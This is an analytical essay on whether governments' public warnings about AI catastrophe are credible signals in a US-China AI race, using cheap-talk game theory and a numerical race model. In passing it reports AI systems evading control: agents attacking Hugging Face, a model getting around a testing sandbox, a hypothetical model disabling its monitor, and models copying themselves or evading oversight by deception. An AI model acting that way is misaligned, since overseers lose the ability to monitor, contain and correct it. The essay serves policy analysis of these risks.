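# Professed Fear of AI Catastrophe as a Strategic Signal Between States

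## Why governments' warnings about AI are hard to take at face value

Professed fear of AI catastrophe is a government's public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause catastrophe, whatever that government believes in private. Rival governments have to decide how far to believe such statements, and China's case shows why this is difficult. In September 2024, a Chinese safety framework released under the guidance of the country's internet regulator warned that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China kept investing heavily in AI, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its leaders' immediate priority as innovation for economic growth. An American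 official who knows both facts might conclude that Beijing is frightened but presses on anyway, that it wrote the warning for foreign audiences, or that people in Beijing disagree with one another.

### Loss of control and the race between states

The most serious of these warnings concern loss of control, in which advanced AI acts against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), applies the term only when systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers scenarios in which people passively cede control as well as those in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to control them.

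Informed people disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it recommended continued monitoring. The evidence has also changed quickly. In February 2026 the international report stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish in the real world. In July escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) at the British AI Security Institute, as The Straits Times notes. Both episodes fell well short of full loss of control, but a government that sounded calm in January and alarmed in September may simply have reacted to the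 news.

When two states race to build advanced AI, a system that escapes in one can do harm in the other. A state that slows down alone therefore gives up its lead and still faces much of the danger. Slowing makes sense mainly if the rival will slow too, and that depends partly on whether the rival is afraid, so each state wants to know what the other really thinks. But each also has reasons not to be fully candid about its own views.

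Before President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in September 2026, two American experts disagreed over how much a statement of concern is worth in an AI race. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued that nobody could check whether China kept any commitment. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the AP that a formal agreement might be near impossible, but that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. Her view assumes that an acknowledgement can be useful before anyone can verify it, which David Sacks's argument leaves little room for. In *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), analysts told CBS News that the distrust was itself one of the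 dangers.

### Four combinations of belief and statement

A government may or may not be afraid in private, and it may or may not profess fear in public. That gives four cases.

| | Professes fear | Professes no fear |
|---|---|---|
| **Afraid in private** | Sincere fear | Feigned confidence |
| **Not afraid in private** | Feigned fear | Sincere confidence |

A hypothetical example can illustrate all of them. A government's national laboratory has just tested a new model, and the science minister reads the secret results on the way to an international conference.

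- Sincere fear: the model switched off the software that was monitoring it, and the laboratory does not know how to prevent a repetition. The minister tells the conference that such systems could escape human control and urges other countries to run the same test.
- Feigned fear: the tests turned up nothing worrying, but the laboratory lags behind a foreign competitor. The minister warns of imminent disaster and calls for a halt to all large training projects, which would freeze the competitor's work while the laboratory catches up.
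- Sincere confidence: the tests turned up nothing worrying, and the minister tells the conference what the engineers say among themselves, that people can keep the technology in hand.
- Feigned confidence: the model switched off its monitor, and the minister announces that the country has mastered the technology and will not slow down for anyone. The hope is that the competitor will give up the race as lost.

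In September 2026 commentators in the United States and China accused the other side of something close to the feigned fear in this list.

The table simplifies. Fear comes in degrees, so a government that thinks catastrophe is possible but unlikely, and speaks as if it were probable, is feigning more fear than it has. Whether a minister believes a warning is also a separate question from whether the warning is accurate, so a cynical warning can still turn out to be right.

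Governments may also use the same words for different fears. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* (The Week, 2026) summarises an argument by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that Chinese leaders do not see AI as an existential threat to humanity and worry more that it could help to start a mass movement against the Communist Party. In his account, American companies already use AI to build better AI, which feeds the worry about a process beyond human control, whereas Chinese companies with limited computing power think that point is a long way off. If Chan is right, a Chinese official could sincerely warn about uncontrolled AI and have a different catastrophe in mind from the one an American listener imagines.

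### Sincere warnings that serve a purpose

A government can believe its own warning and still use it strategically, by choosing which part of a real fear to voice. The Straits Times reports that on 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned that leading American models, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger the computer systems on which China's essential services depend. He may well believe this, and the July intrusion gave him grounds. But the models named in the press account of his article are all American, even though a Chinese model had escaped its sandbox only weeks before.

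The timing of a warning can also be strategic. Chen's article appeared shortly before Xi was due in Washington, when a reminder of American dangers could strengthen China's bargaining position. But it also appeared on the weekend when the head of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slowdown, so the minister may simply have been joining an existing debate. The date alone does not show which explanation is right. The next day the state newspaper Global Times published *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen Qingrui, 2026), which quoted experts who said that anxiety about China was distorting Washington's policies and that no winner of the race could escape the risks of AI. An official could sincerely hold both opinions, and both put the duty to change course on the United States.

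A government's warning about AI may be meant for a third party. In February 2025, on the sidelines of a summit in Paris, Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China abroad and that it did not seem built to test Chinese models at home. They judged that its experts appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government probably backed it mostly because it wanted to take part in global affairs. On that reading, the experts' warnings are sincere but also serve the leadership's diplomatic aims. This is an inference about motives, and the researchers hedge it.

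### Whose belief counts

That example also shows how imprecise it is to speak of what "China" or "the United States" believes. In July 2026 Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (72news.ru, 2026), a Russian report relaying the South China Morning Post, says that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, has rejected restrictions that would hold back AI because of fears. In the same report, Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, says that AI is a piece of engineering built by people, unlike a force of nature. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. One China analyst called this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative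 an outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), but other readers may take it for the journal's own opinion.

Some of the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Gao would restrict systems that can change their own goals or go beyond the parameters their designers set, which are the systems most worrying to someone who fears loss of control. He disagrees with those who want a slowdown about the remedy, but perhaps hardly at all about the danger. A foreign reader who takes "we will not slow down" to mean "we are not afraid" will misread him.

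American institutions also take different positions on AI. Trump resists stronger regulation, arguing that it could let China overtake the United States. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, while senators of both parties have sponsored a bill that covers loss of control over AI.

To judge whether a state is sincere, an observer needs a rule for deciding which of these voices expresses its belief. A useful working rule is to treat the state's belief as the one that would govern decisions requiring sacrifice, such as whether to delay a profitable system, cancel a military project, or give scarce computing power to safety testing. A government that professes fear is sincere if it would make those decisions as a frightened government would, even if half the country's newspapers scoff. Warnings from a ministry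 with no say over any of those decisions reveal little about the state. The leader's private opinion is a less useful guide because outsiders cannot see it and the next leader may not share it. Official documents are easy to see, but committees write them, often to hide a disagreement.

The test has a serious weakness, which the Chinese example at the start illustrates. A frightened government that expects its rival to press on may fund faster AI because it thinks its own engineers are more likely than the rival's to keep a dangerous system under control. A government with no such fear funds faster AI because it wants the growth, so the two budgets look the same. Observers can learn whether a government is afraid only from choices that a frightened government and an unworried one would make differently, and there are few such choices in a race.

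Governments can also have motives other than fear of catastrophe for decisions that burden their own companies. In May 2026 Chinese regulators issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and they name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The burden this puts on Chinese companies is some evidence that the concern is sincere, but a government worried mainly about political order would have just as much reason to issue the same guidelines.

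A state may also not have a single belief about AI risk to test. One ministry may subsidise laboratories while a regulator restrains them, and each choice involves a sacrifice in its own field. The test is also hypothetical, since it concerns what a state would do in circumstances that have mostly not arisen, and an election can change the answer.

### What rivals have professed together

Rival governments have sometimes professed the same fear in the same text. On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England. They affirmed in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, that the most capable models carried "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended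 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a mild phrase for something close to loss of control. They made loose promises to cooperate, to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, and to keep meeting. They encouraged developers to be transparent about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities. No government accepted a limit on its laboratories, a duty to report to the others or any form of inspection.

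At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024, published by the UK government). It refers only to "risks" and "challenges", and its signatories support, call for and advocate various actions without committing to any of them by a given date. A day later, ministers of 27 countries and the European Union went further in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024, reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database). They recognised that "severe risks" could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through deception or copying itself without permission. This describes loss of control far more closely than the Bletchley text did, but it no longer uses the word "catastrophic".

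The ministers planned to work with companies and scholars to identify thresholds at which AI risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), used stronger language, announcing that nations "commit to work together" and had agreed to develop shared thresholds. Anyone who read only the press release would have thought the governments were more firmly bound than the ministers' text made them.

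China signed neither Seoul statement, although Chinese officials attended and took part in the discussions on safety. Beijing may be willing to endorse vague fears but not specific ones. It may also have declined because it has traditionally preferred to handle such matters through the United Nations. Its decision not to sign is consistent with either explanation. The rivals took a narrower joint step next. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, as BOL News recalls in *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* (2026). That principle concerns one use of AI and implies no view on whether AI in general might escape human control.

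The pattern of signatures changed at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, when about sixty governments, including China's, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) but the UK and US refused. The statement covers only civil uses of AI. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* (2025) quotes the signatories' pledge of an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach. The statement has no counterpart to Bletchley's sentence on catastrophic harm and sets no limits on anyone's development of AI.

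The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit statement, apparently for opposite reasons. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *France's AI Action Summit* (2025), a British spokesperson complained that the statement did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", while the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. The US government itself gave no reasons, as the Law Gazette noted, though Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Refusing to sign is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a government believes AI to be, and so is signing. Students of signaling would call the statement cheap talk, because an unworried government could sign it as easily as a frightened one.

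## What talk can and cannot reveal when it costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Most government statements about the dangers of AI fit this description. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still matter a great deal because people act on them. A listener who believes a falsehood will probably make a mistake, and if that mistake also hurts the speaker, the speaker has a reason to be honest.

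### Shared and conflicting interests

Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with a company that wants to hire a worker, Sally, who knows how able she is when the company does not. The company has a demanding job that suits an able person and an easier one that suits a less able person. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company believes her. If the demanding job pays better and she would want it whatever her ability, she claims to be able in either case, and the company learns nothing. In the theory's terms, Sally is the sender, the company is the receiver, and her ability is her type, the hidden fact that the receiver wants to know.

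Many real cases lie between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the paper that founded the subject, studies a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who must act without knowing it. Suppose the sender wants the receiver to think the quantity is somewhat higher than it is. Precise claims then carry no information, because if the receiver discounts every claim by a fixed amount, the sender adds that amount back. Vague claims can still be informative. The sender divides the possible values into bands and reveals only which band contains the true value. A sender who wants to exaggerate a little has no reason to claim the next band up, because that would exaggerate too much. The further apart the two sides' interests are, the less precise the talk becomes, until a single band covers every value. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and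 Kandori, 2021) repaired a flaw in the proof that equilibria of this kind exist, but the theorem stands.

On this theory, a government that wanted its rival to be slightly more careful than the facts warranted might credibly distinguish "manageable" from "severe" risks, but an exact percentage from it would deserve little weight. Even governments with no wish to exaggerate may struggle to be precise. Dilmé (2018), in *Skewed Information Transmission*, considered senders and receivers who differ only in whether they would rather avoid overestimating or underestimating. They can communicate fully if the sender observes the facts perfectly, but even slight noise in the sender's observations makes their communication much less precise. Evidence about AI risk is very noisy, and governments differ over whether overreaction or underreaction is the worse mistake.

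Cheap talk also always has an uninformative equilibrium, which game theorists call babbling. The sender's words have no connection with the truth, so the receiver ignores them, and because the receiver ignores them, the sender has no reason to change what they say. This is an equilibrium because neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is an absurd prediction where interests coincide, since people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also note that people lie less than the theory suggests they should, and that participants in one bargaining experiment did better than purely self-interested players could have done. These findings may apply less to officials who draft a statement on AI for a rival to read, since they have more practice at asking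 what it will achieve.

### Why states misrepresent what they know

In the best-known account of this problem in international relations, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement that avoided the losses of war would leave both better off. One of his answers is that each state has private information about its strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it.

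In Fearon's model, state A decides how much of a disputed issue to take, and state B then accepts this or goes to war. A does not know how bad B would consider a war to be. Fearon lets B announce beforehand which interests it would fight for. If A took less after hearing a tough announcement, B would make one whether or not it meant to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. Fearon shows that, unless A chooses at random among different amounts, it takes the same amount whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had stayed silent.

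Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany was also concealing its intentions. Its chancellor did not want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war, and the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

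In Fearon's case, states want to seem more willing to fight than they are, whereas a state in an AI race may want to seem more frightened than it is. Fearon's logic still applies, because in both cases the announcement conveys no information when every type of sender wants the same reaction from the receiver.

### A model of two states

In a simple model with invented numbers, two states are developing advanced AI, and each must choose whether to race or slow down without seeing the other's choice. The winner gets a prize worth 100. If only one state races, it wins; otherwise each has an even chance. Racing may also cause a catastrophe, in which case each state loses 300 and neither gets the prize. The probability of catastrophe is *p* if both race, 0.8*p* if only one races, and zero if both slow down.

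A state that races alone therefore expects 100 × (1 − 0.8*p*) − 300 × 0.8*p*, or 100 − 320*p*. If both race, each expects 50 − 350*p*. A state that slows while its rival races cannot win the prize but still faces the danger, so it expects −240*p*. If both slow, each expects 50.

Each state's type is its own estimate of *p*, and the two states may disagree. The table compares an unafraid state, which estimates *p* at 0.05, with a frightened one, which estimates it at 0.3.

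| Outcome for the state | Unafraid (*p* = 0.05) | Frightened (*p* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 84 | 4 |
| Both slow | 50 | 50 |
| Both race | 32.5 | −55 |
| It slows alone | −12 | −72 |

The unafraid state does better by racing, whether its rival races or slows. The frightened state does better by matching its rival. If the rival slows, the frightened state gets 50 by slowing and 4 by racing. If the rival races, it gets −55 by racing and −72 by slowing.

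Now suppose the receiver is frightened and does not know whether the sender is. Let *q* be the probability the receiver assigns to the sender slowing. The receiver's expected payoff is 50*q* − 72(1 − *q*) from slowing and 4*q* − 55(1 − *q*) from racing, so slowing is better only if *q* is greater than 17/63, or about 27%.

Before the two states choose whether to race or slow, the sender makes a speech professing fear. If the receiver believed such speeches and slowed, an unafraid sender would race and get 84, instead of the 32.5 it would get if both raced. A frightened sender would slow and get 50 instead of −55. Both types would gain, so both make the speech and the receiver learns nothing from it. A receiver that thought beforehand that the sender had a 20% chance of slowing still thinks so, and races. If the sender was as frightened as the receiver, both states then get −55 when each could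 have had 50. A receiver that started at 40% slows, but it would have done so without the speech.

In the model, senders gain nothing by looking confident. If looking confident could, for example, make a rival drop out because it expected to lose, some senders would have reason to hide their fear.

Farrell and Rabin discuss two games whose payoffs are ordered like those in the table's two columns. The unafraid state's column matches the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A promise to cooperate is worthless in this game because the speaker has no reason to keep it, even if the listener believes it. The frightened state's column matches the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone fails. A hunter who says "I will hunt stag" has good reason to do so if the other believes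 it. The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that the hunter would want to be believed even while planning to catch rabbits, and concluded that the other hunter would have no reason to rely on the promise. The frightened state would also want to be believed even while planning to race, since racing gets it 4 instead of −55 if its rival slows.

Farrell and Rabin suspect that talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters cooperate. They may well be right about hunters, who know they are playing a stag hunt, but a frightened state does not know whether its rival is also frightened or is unafraid and will race regardless. Talk could help two governments if each is already fairly sure that the other is frightened.

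### Two claims in a profession of fear

A receiver can interpret "We are afraid" as a claim that the sender will hold back if its rival does, or as a claim that AI is dangerous. Whether either claim matters depends on what the receiver already thinks.

The frightened receiver already accepts that AI is dangerous, so it only needs to know what the sender will do. An unafraid receiver would race for a payoff of 84 even if it were certain that the sender would keep its promise to slow. It would hold back only if its own estimate of the danger, *p*, rose to about 0.16. At that point, the 50 it gets from matching a rival's restraint is at least as good as the 100 − 320*p* it expects from racing.

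At that point it would still have to be almost certain that the sender was going to slow. The higher its own estimate, the less assurance it needs:

| Receiver's own *p* | Chance of the sender slowing that the receiver needs |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.16 | It races even if certain that the sender will slow |
| 0.2 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 7% |
| Above about 0.45 | It slows whatever the sender does |

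A state that convinces its rival that AI is dangerous can more easily persuade it to trust a promise of restraint. But a state that doesn't fear AI would want its rival to believe in the danger as much as a frightened state would, so the claim that AI is dangerous is cheap talk too.

Even if the receiver knew that the sender's fear was sincere, it would not have to share that fear. Fearon cites an argument by the game theorist John Harsanyi that two fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of an uncertain event. If that were true of governments, a rival's sincere fear would show that the rival had information the receiver lacked, perhaps an alarming test result. Fearon also allows that analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the problem is complicated. Experts who read the same public research on AI disagree widely, so an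 unafraid government can easily attribute a rival's alarm to temperament.

The receiver may have evidence of its own, since both states in an AI race run laboratories. Moreno de Barreda (2010) added a private source of information for the receiver to Crawford and Sobel's model and showed that the sender's messages may then become less informative. In a wide range of cases, the receiver's own information did not make up for this loss. The model does not cover a sender that can prove its claim, because its message is no longer cheap talk.

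### Reputation, risk and a second audience

Some political scientists and economists have argued that statements that require no sacrifice to make can still be informative if lying has consequences later or other people are listening.

Fearon noted one exception to his result, which is that states can build reputations if they deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances. Anne Sartori developed the idea in *The Might of the Pen* (2002). In her account, other governments are less likely to believe a state in later disputes if they have caught it bluffing, so it has reason to be honest now, even if that means conceding something it cares less about.

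In the model, an unafraid state gains 51.5 (84 minus 32.5) by deceiving a frightened rival. It will be honest only if it expects to lose more than that from being disbelieved later. After a race for a decisive technology, there may be few later dealings in which its reputation matters, and by the time the lie is discovered, a new leader may be the one dealing with the damage.

Reputation also works better for promises than for warnings. If a government promises to pause and its rival discovers that it carried on, the rival knows the promise was broken. A false warning is harder to expose, because the absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the danger was low. Suppose an observer thinks the true value of *p* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.3, and then one state races alone without mishap. The chance of that happening was 96% if the danger was low and 76% if it was high. The observer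 should now think it about 56% likely that the danger was low, which is too little to conclude that the warning was a lie. Governments have also avoided promises that a rival could catch them breaking, as the loose wording of the Bletchley Declaration shows.

Robert Trager made a different argument in 2010 in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*. A state that issues a threat, even in private, risks prompting the threatened state to build up its forces or look for allies. A government that cared little about the issue would not run that risk, so the other side can learn something from the threat. Professing fear of AI is usually much safer. In the model, an unafraid state that fails to convince anyone gets 32.5, the same as if it had kept quiet. Some AI warnings do carry a diplomatic risk. When China's minister of state security named American models as a danger shortly before Xi's visit to Washington,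 he risked souring the meeting. But a government that wanted only a stronger bargaining position might have accepted the same risk, so the risk alone does not show that Beijing was frightened.

The most promising of these arguments to apply to AI is that a second audience can make cheap talk credible. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) analyses a sender who can address two listeners separately or together. A company would always like to tell a potential competitor that the market is poor, so the competitor ignores the claim. If the company has to make the same claim in front of its investors, the competitor may believe it, because bad news makes it harder to raise money. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline.

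A government that warns about AI in public also speaks to its own voters, companies and investors. Suppose that when they believe a warning, they demand restrictions or move their money, which lowers the government's payoff by *H*. An unafraid government gains 51.5 from a frightened rival's restraint, so it will feign fear unless *H* is greater than 51.5. A frightened government gains 105 if its rival believes it, so it will profess fear as long as *H* is less than 105. When *H* is between 51.5 and 105, only a frightened government issues the warning, so the rival can believe it. Issuing the warning carries no penalty unless listeners at home believe it and respond.

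The model does not determine how large *H* is for any real government, or even whether it is a cost. Some voters like to hear their leaders warn about AI, and a leading company may welcome rules that hold back its smaller competitors. In those cases the domestic audience gives an unafraid government another reason to sound alarmed. A government with tight control over its press can also say one thing abroad and another at home, so its domestic audience no longer deters it from feigning alarm. If *H* is above 105, even a frightened government keeps quiet in public.

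An audience can also ruin a conversation that would have worked in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Their example is a summit at which every negotiating statement is public, so the leaders might only posture. Private talks may therefore be more useful than speeches for two governments that already have some interest in being candid with each other about AI. *Lobbying with two audiences* shows that the effect of the setting changes when a sender can certify what it says. If neither listener would have believed the sender in private, it can no longer gain credibility by addressing both at once. Speaking in public can also suppress information that each listener would have received alone.

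Sometimes the sender is better off if nobody can tell what it thinks. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who must choose between two employees for a promotion and wants both to stay. If he says who will get it, the other leaves, so he says nothing. A government that wants its own laboratories to keep investing but its rival to be cautious may prefer to be vague for a similar reason.

### Does more information make a race safer?

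*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) challenges the assumption, made so far, that it is good for rivals to know more about each other. In its formal model of a race for a dangerous military technology, more knowledge is not always better. Each state has some research capability and decides how much of its effort to put into safety, which slows it down but makes a disaster less likely if it wins. The paper compares races in which neither state knows its own capability, races in which each knows only its own, and races in which both capabilities are public.

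Public information about capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If the states learn that one is far ahead, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners on safety and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both may drop safety precautions in the hope of winning. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when a small lead counts for little, and more dangerous when it almost guarantees victory and the rivalry is intense. States that don't know even their own capabilities never create more risk than states that know them privately, since a state that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind also cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

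Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force also overestimated the Soviet programme, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when Washington discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They suggest that the race might have been avoided if Moscow had credibly shared its real capabilities. The launch of Sputnik that same October illustrates the opposite, that a close competitor's public demonstration of its capabilities can speed up a race. The United States had not treated its own satellite programme as urgent, but after Sputnik it sped up the programme and launched a satellite less than four months later. These cases were chosen to fit the model and do not test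 it.

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before very advanced AI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race could make relations more stable. The results of Emery-Xu and colleagues give some support to transparency in the early stages of a technology, when progress is unpredictable, but much less near the end of a close race.

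Their model, however, is about capabilities, not beliefs. Its states agree on how dangerous the technology is, and they cannot choose what to reveal, which the researchers leave to future work. It therefore does not show whether a race would become safer if each government knew how frightened the other was. In the model with the prize of 100, two frightened states would benefit from knowing this, because each could then expect the other to slow. An unafraid state would lose the chance to exploit its rival if its lack of fear were exposed, because the rival would race.

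In practice, a warning about AI may also reveal something about capabilities. If a government announces that its best model disabled the software monitoring it, its rival also learns how advanced that model is. A warning that AI will soon be powerful enough to escape human control implies that the winner of the race will gain a great deal. If the rival concludes that winning is worth more than it had thought, it will need to be more frightened to hold back, and its threshold will rise above 0.16.

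## Feigning fear to slow a rival

In September 2026 Chinese state newspapers accused the heads of leading American AI companies of something close to feigned fear. The argument that feigning fear pays has four premises:

1. The sender is behind in the race, or has a lead that it wants to protect.
2. The rival would slow down if it believed the warning.
3. The sender would slow down less than the rival, or not at all.
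4. The sender would lose little if the rival found out.

### When the deception would pay

Most states in a race have some motive to feign fear, but its strength varies. In the two-state model, an unafraid state with an even chance of winning gains 51.5 when a frightened rival slows down. A state that expected to lose would gain more, because the rival's restraint would let it win a race it expected to lose. A state certain to win anyway would gain only 4, because catastrophe is less likely when one state races instead of two.

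The United States was ahead of China in AI in 2026, but measures of its lead differ. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in Global Times, cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. A gap that small gave American companies good reason to worry about their lead. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates that the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. With a lead that large, the United States would have less need to feign fear to slow China down.

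A rival that believes the warning may still race if the warning also persuades it that winning is worth more. Suppose a warning raises an unafraid rival's estimate of *p*, the probability of catastrophe if both race, from 0.05 to 0.2. If the prize is worth 100, the rival prefers to hold back once its estimate passes about 0.16, provided it can count on the other state to do the same. But if the warning also convinces the rival that the prize is worth 200, that threshold rises to 0.25, and it races.

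Talk about AI's importance has helped to spur a rival before. In 2017 China announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The US Defense Department's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Chinese plan was a boast rather than a warning, and it was hardly the only reason for the spending, but a rival can also learn from a vivid warning how much is at stake.

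The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claimed that Chinese leaders did not really believe in superintelligence, because they seemed content to trail the United States by a year or two. If so, an American warning would either have had no effect on them or taught them that the gap mattered.

A state that feigns fear may also slow itself first, because its own voters and scientists are better placed than foreigners to act on the warning. American politics in the late summer of 2026 gave some idea of how this can happen. ChinaTalk's podcast transcript *ModelTalk* describes worries about AI safety merging with anger over data centres, until the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative broadcaster Tucker Carlson were on the same side. Feigning fear is therefore riskier for an open society than for one with a controlled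 press.

A leading state may also be able to slow its rival by slowing down itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy and learn from American work. If American companies held back their new models, Chinese laboratories would have less to learn from and would probably slow down too. If so, a real American slowdown would shrink the lead less than many people assume, which makes pretending to slow down less attractive.

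A false warning is hard to expose, but being caught could hurt a state that later needs to be believed. Suppose the two states in the model will run a second race on the same terms, the rival is sure to discover any deception before then, and it would believe a sender with an honest record. If the sender has become frightened by the time of the second race, being disbelieved lowers its payoff by 105, from 50 to −55. The deception gained it 51.5, so deceiving was a mistake only if the sender had at least a 49% chance of becoming frightened. This would not deter a government convinced that AI is harmless, but it might deter one that was unsure.

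### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for slower AI development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" when others proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

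Amodei proposed three steps, none of which would halt the training of new models:

- AI companies would give outside evaluators continuing access to their work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could check compliance.

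Amodei combined his AI slowdown plan with proposed measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. He also wanted action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

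Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes the Anthropic CEO's argument that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He concluded that they should keep that lead "as large as possible". People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that the China-targeted measures "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years.

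The other company heads responded quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. On Sunday Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down.

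On Monday 14 September, the state-owned China Daily replied with an editorial calling the executives' statements a "coordinated play". The newspaper said the Americans wanted to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It also compared the proposed coordination to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes the editorial at length.

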